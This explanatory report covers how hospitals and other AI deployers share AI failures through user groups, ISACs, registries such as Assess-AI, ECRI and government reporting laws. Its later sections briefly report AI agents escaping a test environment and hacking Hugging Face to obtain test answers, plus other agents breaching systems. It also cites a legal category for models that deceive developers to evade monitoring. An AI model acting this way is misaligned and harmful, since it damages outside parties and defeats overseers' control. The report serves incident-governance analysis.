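# Networks for sharing AI failures among the organizations that deploy AI

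## What deployer networks are and how a report moves through one

Hospitals, banks and software companies increasingly rely on AI systems that somebody else built. When a system fails at one organization, the same failure has often happened, or soon will happen, at others using the same product. Peer networks are standing arrangements, formal or informal, through which these organizations tell one another about failures. Most of their designs are older than modern AI. Computer customers formed their first user group in 1955, and US industries began pooling security warnings in the years after 1998.

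The history of the Epic Sepsis Model illustrates the gap such networks are meant to fill. This hospital tool scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Other hospitals were using the same software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The researchers published the count in November 2021, nineteen months after Michigan's pause, and they describe no channel that carried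 Michigan's decision to the other three systems at the time. Staff at other hospitals may have heard about it informally, but a hospital where nobody did would most likely have had to find the problem for itself.

Published results may not reach every organization that uses a tool. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study at a county system with two hospitals, found that the tool's first version did little better than random alerts. Several other hospitals had already published poor results. Epic released a second version in 2022, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations were still using the first one in August 2025. Some of them may know about the poor results and have reasons to keep using it, but it seems unlikely that all of them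 do.

### Terms

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or products, whether or not it built the system. A developer trains the model and usually runs it for others. In the sepsis case, the hospitals are deployers and Epic Systems, a medical records company, is the developer. The roles can overlap slightly. The four health systems that tested the second version each tuned it on their own past patients first, so each ran a slightly different model.

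An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that someone set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter because many of them usually come before a serious accident and share its causes, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025). *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. An ordinary reporting system would probably never record the other 48.

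A complaint from one nurse is a report. A signal is a pattern in reports or outcome data that suggests a fault and calls for investigation. The doubled alert rate is a signal, but it is not proof of a fault. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert.

The same figures show why a failure rate needs a denominator, the number of times people used a system, as well as a count of failures. Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so each patient had become more than twice as likely to set one off. A count of alerts alone would not have shown this. Most reports of AI failures come with no denominator. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a set of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm,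 but nobody can tell from them what share of uses did harm.

### Four kinds of network

| Kind | Who joins | What they share | Who holds it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User group | Customers of one product | Workarounds, complaints, requests for changes | The group or the vendor | Members, and usually the vendor |
| ISAC (information sharing and analysis center) | Organizations in one sector | Warnings of attacks and weaknesses | The center's staff | Members, as far as the sender allows; sometimes government |
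| Clinical registry | Sites that use a treatment, device or tool | The same facts about every use | The registry, often a medical society's | Each site sees its own results; pooled findings may go wider |
| Confidential reporting body | Individual staff or whole organizations | Accounts of errors and near misses | A custodian | The custodian sees the original, everyone else a version without names |

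The first computer user group was SHARE. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 22nd* traces it to an August 1955 meeting in Santa Monica, where representatives of seventeen groups that had ordered IBM's 704 computer met after an IBM symposium. They first worked together on code to ease the move from the older 701. By SHARE's own account, members' discussions of how the 704 handled numbers too large or too small for it led to the development of interrupts, which let a machine pause its work to deal with an event. So from very early on, customers were discussing a product's awkward behavior with each other and getting the design changed. Salus (2015), in *User Groups, Conferences, and Workshops*, lists the groups that followed for Univac, Burroughs, Bendix and DEC machines, and notes that manufacturers funded them all. Their descendants include Epic's User Groups, which Joyce,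 Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, count among the places where hospitals now learn about AI tools, so hospitals with the sepsis model have a common forum, though the vendor leads it.

ISACs began with *Presidential Decision Directive 63*, which President Clinton issued in May 1998. Clinton told officials to encourage companies to set up a center that would gather reports of intrusions and weaknesses, analyze them, remove sensitive details and pass them to industry and to a new center at the FBI. The companies would design their center, which would have no regulatory or police role, and Clinton suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. Clinton proposed one center, but industry built separate ones for different sectors. Nineteen technology firms announced theirs in January 2001, and it was the fourth, according to Nextgov's *IT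 firms unite to share security info* (2001). The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates the centers, now has 28 member organizations.

A clinical registry collects the same facts about every use of a treatment, device or tool across many sites, whether or not anyone complains. The American College of Radiology runs a registry for AI tools called Assess-AI. It automatically collects outcome data from participating organizations and reports back to each on how its tools are performing. Joyce and colleagues expect such pooled data to reveal trends sooner than any one hospital could.

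At a confidential reporting body, a custodian receives each report, removes identities and decides what to pass on to others. In US medicine, patient safety organizations (PSOs) do this, receiving reports of medical errors under a federal legal privilege. The nonprofit ECRI runs one. The best-known example outside medicine is the system pilots use to report their own near misses.

### Six steps of a report

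Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool stops alerting on patients in one ward after a software update. Six things have to happen for the news to reach another hospital in a usable form: somebody notices the failure, somebody records it, the hospital submits the record, a custodian removes identifying information, analysts review the record, and an alert goes out. An informal network can skip some of these steps, but doing so has drawbacks.

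AI failures are harder to notice than most medical errors. Patients and their families often catch ordinary mistakes early, but as Joyce and colleagues observe, they mostly cannot see the AI, and staff may not realize that a tool has AI in it. A consistent error can also look like normal behavior. In the imagined ward, the only sign of failure is missing alerts. Registries are good at detecting such failures because a site whose numbers have changed stands out from the rest. The other kinds of network depend on someone becoming suspicious, though at a user group, another customer's complaint tells people where to look.

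Someone then has to record the failure. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a January 2026 survey of Swiss physicians about faults in electronic medical records, found that they preferred telling colleagues and supervisors to telling the IT department or using formal reporting channels. User groups suit that habit because members can report a failure by talking about it, but this leaves no record to analyze later. ISACs and confidential bodies receive only what members have written down. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has tried to make reporting easier by adding an AI flag to its ordinary safety report. A clinical reviewer and the AI tool's designated owners then work out the severity and cause of flagged events, including those that did no harm.

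The record should at least name the product, version, setting, output and severity. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues found that a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A warning about "scores above 20" would mean quite different things at the two places. Registries capture such details well because they fix the fields in advance, but a registry with no field for the ward would miss this fault.

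Many reports stop at submission, when an organization has to send them outside. This step is easiest with registries, because once a hospital has joined, it sends data without having to decide again for each embarrassing event. Confidential bodies exist largely to make organizations less reluctant to submit. User groups seem weak when the complaint is serious and the customer depends on a vendor who is present. In other safety-critical fields, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026), the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on incentives and on whether people have a confidential or non-punitive way to report. An increase in reports can therefore mean more failures or just more willingness to admit them.

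ISACs have also had to encourage their members to share. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, told a conference panel that in the early days of the financial sector's ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She recalled that the financial ISAC then made sharing easier, and "when they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more."

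That recollection complicates the next step, which is removing identities to protect the reporter. Confidential bodies do this best, and user groups hardly do it. But sharing names among members can build trust, and the details that would identify a hospital (its patients, its settings, an unusual product) are often what a second hospital needs to judge whether the fault applies to it. Numerical data can be shared in a way that partly avoids this problem. The four systems in the 2026 sepsis study each ran the analysis on their own premises and pooled only the results, so no patient data moved between them.

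At the analysis stage, registries can calculate rates because they have denominators. Confidential bodies collect first-hand accounts, which are better for finding causes because witnesses can describe conditions that everyone will soon forget. ISAC analysts know attacks but may have little experience with tools that fail without an attacker. Only the user group can draw on the vendor's engineers, who can look inside a proprietary model, though the vendor decides whether they share what they find.

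Sending alerts is the ISACs' main business and the step they do best, but they worry about volume. On the same panel, Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center asked how to get things out faster "without it becoming noise." A registry that reports on a fixed schedule may be too slow to count as a warning. If no alert comes, the second hospital has to look for reports itself, and official databases are a poor place to find them. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of several regulators' records for failures of AI devices. The records had no AI-specific codes and very uneven detail, and reports had to be screened by hand.

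### How far a warning may travel

Deployers will say more if they can control where the news goes. Security teams do this with the traffic light protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. They had used it for nearly two decades by the time of CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the standard. In FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0, the labels are:

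- RED: only the individuals who received the message, such as the people present at a meeting.
- AMBER: the recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know. The variant AMBER+STRICT stops at the organization.
- GREEN: the recipient's wider community, but no public channel.
- CLEAR: anyone.

A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. The labels have no legal force and work only because community members honor them.

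The Traffic Light Protocol's labels produce some odd results when applied to AI failures, though a sender can avoid them by adding a line of instructions. Under CISA's chart of cases, an ordinary ISAC member may not forward an AMBER warning to fellow members, but the center's management may if the sender addressed the warning to the center. An organization also may not pass AMBER material to its outside service providers, which in the chart's examples include payment and heating companies. An AI developer seems to be such a provider, so a hospital that received an AMBER warning about a model could not show it to the model's developer without asking the sender first. If the sender of a GREEN warning does not define the community it is meant for, recipients should assume the cybersecurity community, so a warning about a sepsis tool might reach hospitals' security staff but not their physicians.

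In January 2025 CISA also published a voluntary sharing procedure specifically for AI, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, for adopters of AI as well as providers and developers. It covers how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency may do with that information. About 150 specialists from government and industry helped shape it through two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. Because the playbook is about cybersecurity, it is more useful to a deployer with a security problem than to a hospital whose tool has degraded because its patients changed. The procedure also runs through a government agency, and some people who favor sharing would rather not report there first.

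### Who should hear first

In April 2020, Michigan could have told other hospitals, Epic, a regulator, or the newspapers. It could in principle have told them all, but each additional audience makes a report riskier to send, and the first recipient often decides how much the next one learns. People who want more sharing of AI failures disagree about who should be told first. Some think deployers should warn one another, because they run the same tool and can switch it off the same day. Others would send reports to a government body, which can investigate and order a developer to act. Others want the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, to tell each other, since a developer can repair a model for all its users at once. Some want failures made public, so that the news also reaches people outside any network, including those the system harmed.

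## The case for deployers warning one another

People who want deployers to warn one another first mostly start from where failures show up. Joyce and colleagues, who consulted hospitals, AI companies and regulators for their March 2026 paper, argue that hospitals are still working out how to govern AI, so they need to talk to each other to learn about new risks quickly. The full argument has four parts:

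- Deployers see real use. A developer tests a tool before selling it, but hospital staff watch it work on patients every day.
- Many faults come from the way a tool interacts with local equipment, patients and routines, so they do not exist until someone deploys it.
- The same product runs at many sites, so a fault at one of them has probably appeared, or will appear, at others.
- People will tell a peer things that they would keep from a regulator, who can punish them, or from a vendor they depend on.

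If all of this is right, the organization that encounters a failure usually knows about it first, and the people who most need to hear about it are also the least risky to tell. US health care is a good place to check this because hospitals already have several networks for AI, some working and others still mostly at the announcement stage.

### What hospitals can see

The claim about real use is the easiest to support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacks the ability to assess how AI models perform once it has authorized them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Joyce and colleagues note that many AI systems for documentation and administration fall outside the agency's authority. These seem to include most ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In a 2026 survey by the safety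 nonprofit ECRI, scribes were the AI tools respondents encountered most often. So perhaps only vendors and their customers are watching for faults in some of the most common AI tools in hospitals.

If the vendor hosts the tool, it can see outputs from every customer, which no hospital can. But it generally cannot see what the doctor did with an output, or what happened to the patient, unless a customer tells it.

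Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, explain that a radiology AI tool may do worse at a hospital than in the studies behind its clearance because the hospital's patients, scanners, imaging protocols and workflow are different. The change can be as small as a new slice thickness on a CT scanner, an example that Dana Smetherman, head of the American College of Radiology (ACR), gives in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. An individual radiologist might never connect the new thickness with a change in the AI's results.

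A hospital can get disappointing results even when nothing is wrong with the software. Coombs and colleagues point out that a disease is often rarer at a hospital than in the data used to clear a tool, so a smaller share of the tool's alerts are correct. Suppose a tool catches 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. If 10% of scans show a bleed, about two in three alerts are correct. If only 2% do, just over one in four are. Doctors at a hospital with the lower rate may start ignoring the alerts, and retesting the software on the original data would not reveal why so many are wrong.

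Peer warnings seem most useful when a fault appears only under certain conditions but many sites share them, such as a recent upgrade to a popular scanner. The more a fault depends on local conditions, the less useful a warning about it should be to other sites. If a fault comes from the software alone, every site will have it, but the developer could probably find it too. Comparing sites also helps to find the cause. If a tool gets worse at only one hospital, something at that hospital probably changed. If it gets worse everywhere in the same week, the vendor's latest update is a likely cause.

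Pooling reports also helps with rare faults. If an error occurs once in 5,000 uses and each hospital uses the tool 1,000 times a month, one hospital would need about 15 months to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Twenty hospitals together would need about three weeks, assuming somebody recognizes the error and tells the rest.

Monitoring is also expensive to do alone. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson, who heads the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recalled talking to one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Many places do much less. In an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage.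 The study suggests that regional networks could support small hospitals.

### Comparing hospitals automatically

The most developed attempt to compare sites is Assess-AI, a registry for imaging AI that the American College of Radiology launched in November 2024. Radiology was a natural place to begin because it accounted for more than three-quarters of the 1,016 AI algorithms the FDA had cleared by about then, according to Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*.

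For an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, for example, the hospital sends the registry the AI's result for each scan, the text of the radiologist's report, technical details of the scan and patient details such as age and sex. Software from the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs at the hospital and helps staff strip out identifying information, and they can preview the data before it leaves. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the date of the scan is the only protected health information the registry requires.

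The ACR then uses a commercial language model to work out what the radiologist concluded, because reports are free text and vary a lot between radiologists and hospitals. The model receives each report with a question, such as whether the radiologist reports a hemorrhage, and answers "positive" or "negative." If the answer matches the AI tool's result, the case is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. The ACR calls the model's answer "surrogate ground truth," because no radiologist has labeled the case for the registry and language models can misread a report.

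Each hospital gets back a set of dashboards. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart, updated monthly, that compares a hospital's concordance rate for a particular tool with the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. Hospitals cannot see one another's figures. If discordant cases increase, staff working behind the hospital's own firewall can match them to patients, then look at the scan, the report and the AI output together to decide which was wrong.

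By the spring of 2026 the registry covered a dozen uses of imaging AI, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes, and estimating a child's bone age (American College of Radiology, 2026). Fees run from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for organizations new to the ACR's registries. That seems cheap next to the millions Anderson's hospital was spending, but the registry covers only imaging, and staff still have to investigate the discordant cases.

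Evidence that Assess-AI has caught a failing tool is harder to find. Coombs and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which concordance dips after a scanner's software upgrade. Staff could filter the results by scanner and software version, find the connection, and raise it with the IT department and the vendor. The ACR also published a technical paper on the registry in its journal in 2026, which, according to the college's summary, covers design, infrastructure and functions. The college does not appear to have published any measured cases of drift, meaning a change in a tool's performance over time.

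Participation may still be low. An undated Radiology Business article reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing contracts or getting connected. The number has probably grown since, but with only four systems, a hospital could learn little from a "national" rate about how its tool compares with the same tool elsewhere.

Concordance is also an imperfect measure. If the AI and the radiologist both miss the same bleed, the case counts as a match. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a September 2026 study, tested shared monitoring of two AI tools that read chest X-rays at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK. The researchers found few signs of drift in the tools. But over three months, agreement between people and AI held steady at one trust and rose at the other,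 and the researchers link the rise to automation. Radiologists may have begun to defer to the AI. If that happened at a hospital in Assess-AI, its tool would appear to be improving.

### Reporting single errors to ECRI

Assess-AI works because a radiologist writes a report that the registry can compare with the AI's result. Most hospital AI has no such check. Nobody writes a second set of notes to compare with an ambient scribe's, so its errors usually become known only if someone notices and reports them.

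ECRI has collected such reports about medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. In August 2026 it opened the network explicitly to AI errors. Clinicians and hospitals can report a suspected error for free and in confidence, whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI's biomedical engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and follow up with whoever sent it. If they conclude that other hospitals are at risk, ECRI issues a hazard report that explains the problem and recommends what to do about it.

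With this arrangement, a hospital can warn others without diagnosing the fault itself. But it cannot keep the news among hospitals, because ECRI also informs manufacturers and regulators about the hazards it finds. So people who favor ECRI's approach only have to believe that a body hospitals already trust should hear first, not that peers should hear instead of the government. Separately from this network, ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run a PSO that has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events of all kinds.

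The survey that ECRI published with the August announcement had 124 respondents, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

That last figure represents about eleven people, and people with an interest in AI errors may have been more likely to answer. The survey also didn't measure how often respondents used the tools, and it counted someone who saw one bad output all year the same as someone who saw hundreds, so the results cannot show how often the tools fail. The most useful number may be the 35% who could not say whether they had seen a safety problem, since most of the respondents are responsible for knowing about such problems.

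### Working networks and announced ones

Several other groups come up in discussions of how hospitals can learn from each other about AI. Their current work is often quite different from their stated plans.

The Health AI Partnership started in 2021 and has more than 35 member organizations, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026). From September 2024 to September 2025, it ran a program in which more experienced organizations helped five providers, mostly community clinics that serve poorer patients, adopt an AI tool for the first time. The tools included ambient scribes, a sepsis model, and a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The providers had trouble judging how their tools performed in practice and making sense of the vendors' data. Their advisers helped them choose measures and collect baseline figures.

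This is useful groundwork, because a clinic that cannot measure how well its tool works will detect few failures it could warn others about. However, the partnership mainly shares advice on choosing and running AI. Its members may well mention failures at its events, but it does not seem to have a system for reporting them.

The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) has planned something closer to a warning system since it began. Sixteen US health systems, including Cleveland Clinic, Johns Hopkins Medicine and Duke Health, formed TRAIN with Microsoft in March 2024 (American Hospital Association, 2024). Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy Responsible AI Network* (2024) described plans for a national registry where organizations would share data on how safe and effective AI tools are in real use. The registry would be federated, which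 usually means that each hospital keeps its own data and shares only results. TRAIN later expanded to Europe. When hospital groups from Leicester and Northamptonshire became its first English members, Digital Health's *NHS trust group joins European network for responsible use of AI* still described the registry as something members would help develop, and it does not appear to have opened.

CHAI has changed its plans more than once. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI before hospitals bought it. They dropped the idea in early 2025, and Anderson now calls it a misstep because clinicians turned out to care more about monitoring the tools they already had. In 2025 he told Fierce Healthcare that health systems would publish their local performance results in a CHAI registry, using common measures, and that there was "no place, yet, anywhere" to do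 this. Eleven health systems signed up as founders.

The registry that CHAI has built so far mostly carries information from vendors to hospitals. It holds model cards, which are standard descriptions of a tool's training data, intended use and fairness. When the registry launched, Healthcare Dive reported that developers could enter their own tools for free. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (February 2026) says that a test version opened to founding partners in late 2025, and describes it as a place for model cards and a common intake route for vendors and health systems. A way for hospitals to send news to one another through the registry still seems to be only planned.

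CHAI has also had political trouble. In October 2025 two senior US health officials accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and attacked its ties to the Biden administration. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, then left. Hospitals do not seem to have followed, as CHAI still counted more than 200 health systems as members in February 2026. But the episode suggests that a network can face political opposition even without official powers.

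Epic's User Groups are an obvious place to mention a failure in one of Epic's tools, but little is publicly known about what members say there about AI failures. Many organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, so if members did raise its problems, those organizations either did not hear the warnings or were not persuaded by them.

### Whether peers speak freely

These groups are a poor test of the claim that people tell their peers what they would hide from a vendor, because vendors belong to most of them. Microsoft helped found TRAIN, a medical records vendor was one of the advisers in the Health AI Partnership's program, and Epic leads its own user forums. Assess-AI and ECRI do not test the claim either, because hospitals rely on a trusted intermediary and do not have to be frank with each other directly. Assess-AI hides each hospital's figures from the others, and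 ECRI takes reports in confidence.

Hospitals may also find it hard to be frank with one another. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026), its annual list of the top ten patient safety concerns, ranks AI in diagnosis first. It also includes failure to recognize and report harm, and a culture of blame that gets in the way of learning. Staff who fear blame inside their own hospital may not be any more open with another one. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbors, which would protect hospitals from legal penalties for sharing information about AI risks in good faith. The proposal suggests that hospitals don't yet feel safe sharing this information with their peers.

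The claim could still be true in relative terms, since another hospital cannot impose a fine or withdraw the software. But so far, the evidence from health care supports pooling reports through an intermediary more than relying on peers to be open with each other.

### Telling an AI error from any other error

A more basic objection is that hospitals often do not know when AI is at fault. Suppose a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert and a patient gets antibiotics two hours late. Staff may well write "delayed treatment" in the safety report and never mention the tool. Joyce and colleagues expect this kind of misattribution, and add that frequent software updates can change a tool's risks. If the hospital attributes the event to human error, no network will pass it on as an AI failure.

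Duke Health's AI flag is a partial answer. The flag is part of the ordinary safety report, so staff do not have to learn a second system or prove anything about the AI. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from Duke's AI governance team join the usual review of each flagged event and look for the cause with the people responsible for the tool. This moves the hard judgment from a busy nurse to people who know how the tool works. Duke keeps other complaints about AI, such as poor usability or unfair results, in a separate database. Its dashboards track problems by tool, severity and location, which should make it easier to notice when one tool is involved in several events that looked unrelated.

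The flag still depends on someone suspecting that AI was involved. Some health systems reduce this dependence by having a governance team member or an AI specialist review every safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable inventory of all the AI in use, so that a reviewer could check which tools a ward was using even if the report named none. They suggest that hospitals could eventually share parts of these inventories automatically, with each hospital choosing what to share and with whom. These measures require expertise that many organizations lack. In the Health AI Partnership's program, both staff and leaders at the five providers were often unfamiliar with basic AI concepts.

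However, hospitals do not always have to settle the question before they warn anyone. ECRI accepts reports of suspected errors and investigates them itself. Assess-AI detects disagreements between the AI and the radiologist without anyone having to say which was wrong. Uncertain reports can also become more informative when a network combines them. If five hospitals that use the same model each report delayed sepsis treatment, the network has a lead worth following that no single hospital would have had. Accepting uncertain reports also brings more false alarms, and the network will need people with the time and skill to sort through them.

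## The case for reporting to governments

A peer network can follow up on an uncertain report only as far as others cooperate. ECRI can ask a hospital or vendor for more detail but cannot make them answer, and it may never hear from a hospital that chooses not to report. People who favor reporting to a public authority start from this weakness. A government can compel reports, fine companies that withhold them, watch several industries at once, and sometimes order a fix. Its officials also answer to the public, including people harmed by AI failures who would never belong to a network of hospitals or banks.

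Companies have sometimes been slow to report AI failures when reporting was voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Both companies develop AI, but a hospital or bank that deploys it has similar reasons to wait.

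Seeing failures across sectors matters more for frontier models than for a sepsis tool. Suppose an update makes a model drop the word "not" from some long summaries. A hospital finds the error in a discharge note, a bank in a loan file, and a law firm in a contract. Each industry's network sees only one case, which looks like an employee's mistake. An authority that received all three reports would have reason to suspect the model. The developer might too, if its customers complained.

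Mandatory reporting could also produce better data. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the public AI Incident Database, gave careful companies a reason to want official figures. Customers trust aviation because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Without such statistics, McGregor said, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused.

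The case is strong in principle. The rules that governments have actually written are much narrower.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | How fast | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
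| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that put high-risk systems on the market | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest kinds | In practice, the same dates |
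| US device rules | Device manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | In force |
| US device rules | Hospitals and other care facilities | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days | In force |

### What the state laws cover

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would add incident reporting and override some state law. For now, the binding US rules on frontier models come from the states.

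All three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

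Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on a real case. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available. The test was meant to measure hacking skill and apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the case probably meets the condition that the behavior wasn't deliberately provoked. The hardest condition to show is an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. They also object that finding out whether a model was deceptive often takes an investigation, which a report is supposed to start.

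An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set an even higher bar for incidents, tying them to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The state later adopted California's definition.

These laws barely cover deployers. If a hospital's AI summaries start dropping the word "not," neither the hospital nor the developer has to tell a state. Even if a patient were injured, they probably still wouldn't have to, because the injury must result from something like stolen model weights or a loss of control. A deployer can still submit a report voluntarily, because the text of SB 53 on CounselStack provides a reporting channel for members of the public as well as developers.

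Deployers are also unlikely to learn much from what others report. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot get these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's emergency office shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and starting in 2027 it will produce its own report on incidents. A bank that uses the model involved could therefore learn of an incident well after state officials do.

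### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU requires deployers to report serious incidents, but only for what its AI Act calls high-risk systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI in many medical devices. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, which is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Other deployers would normally hear about the problem from the provider, which must inform them when it corrects or withdraws a system.

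Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, adds that a provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. This rule is sensible for AI because the cause of an incident often takes weeks to find.

Articles 26 and 73 have little effect so far. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 26 will now apply from December 2027 to most stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. Even afterward, a software company whose coding agent deletes a customer's database usually won't have to report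 it, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system.

In the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses, so a hospital that catches its sepsis tool failing in one ward before any patient is harmed would have no serious incident to report, even though other hospitals would want to know about the failure. Article 26 goes a little further, because a deployer that believes a system presents a serious enough risk must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

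Many other countries have no such rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record that a provision is absent.

### The EU inquiry into OpenAI

Article 55 has been in use for longer, and it shows how mandatory reporting works when the authority is not satisfied. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach, though whether it had to is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious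 incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied at all, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty."

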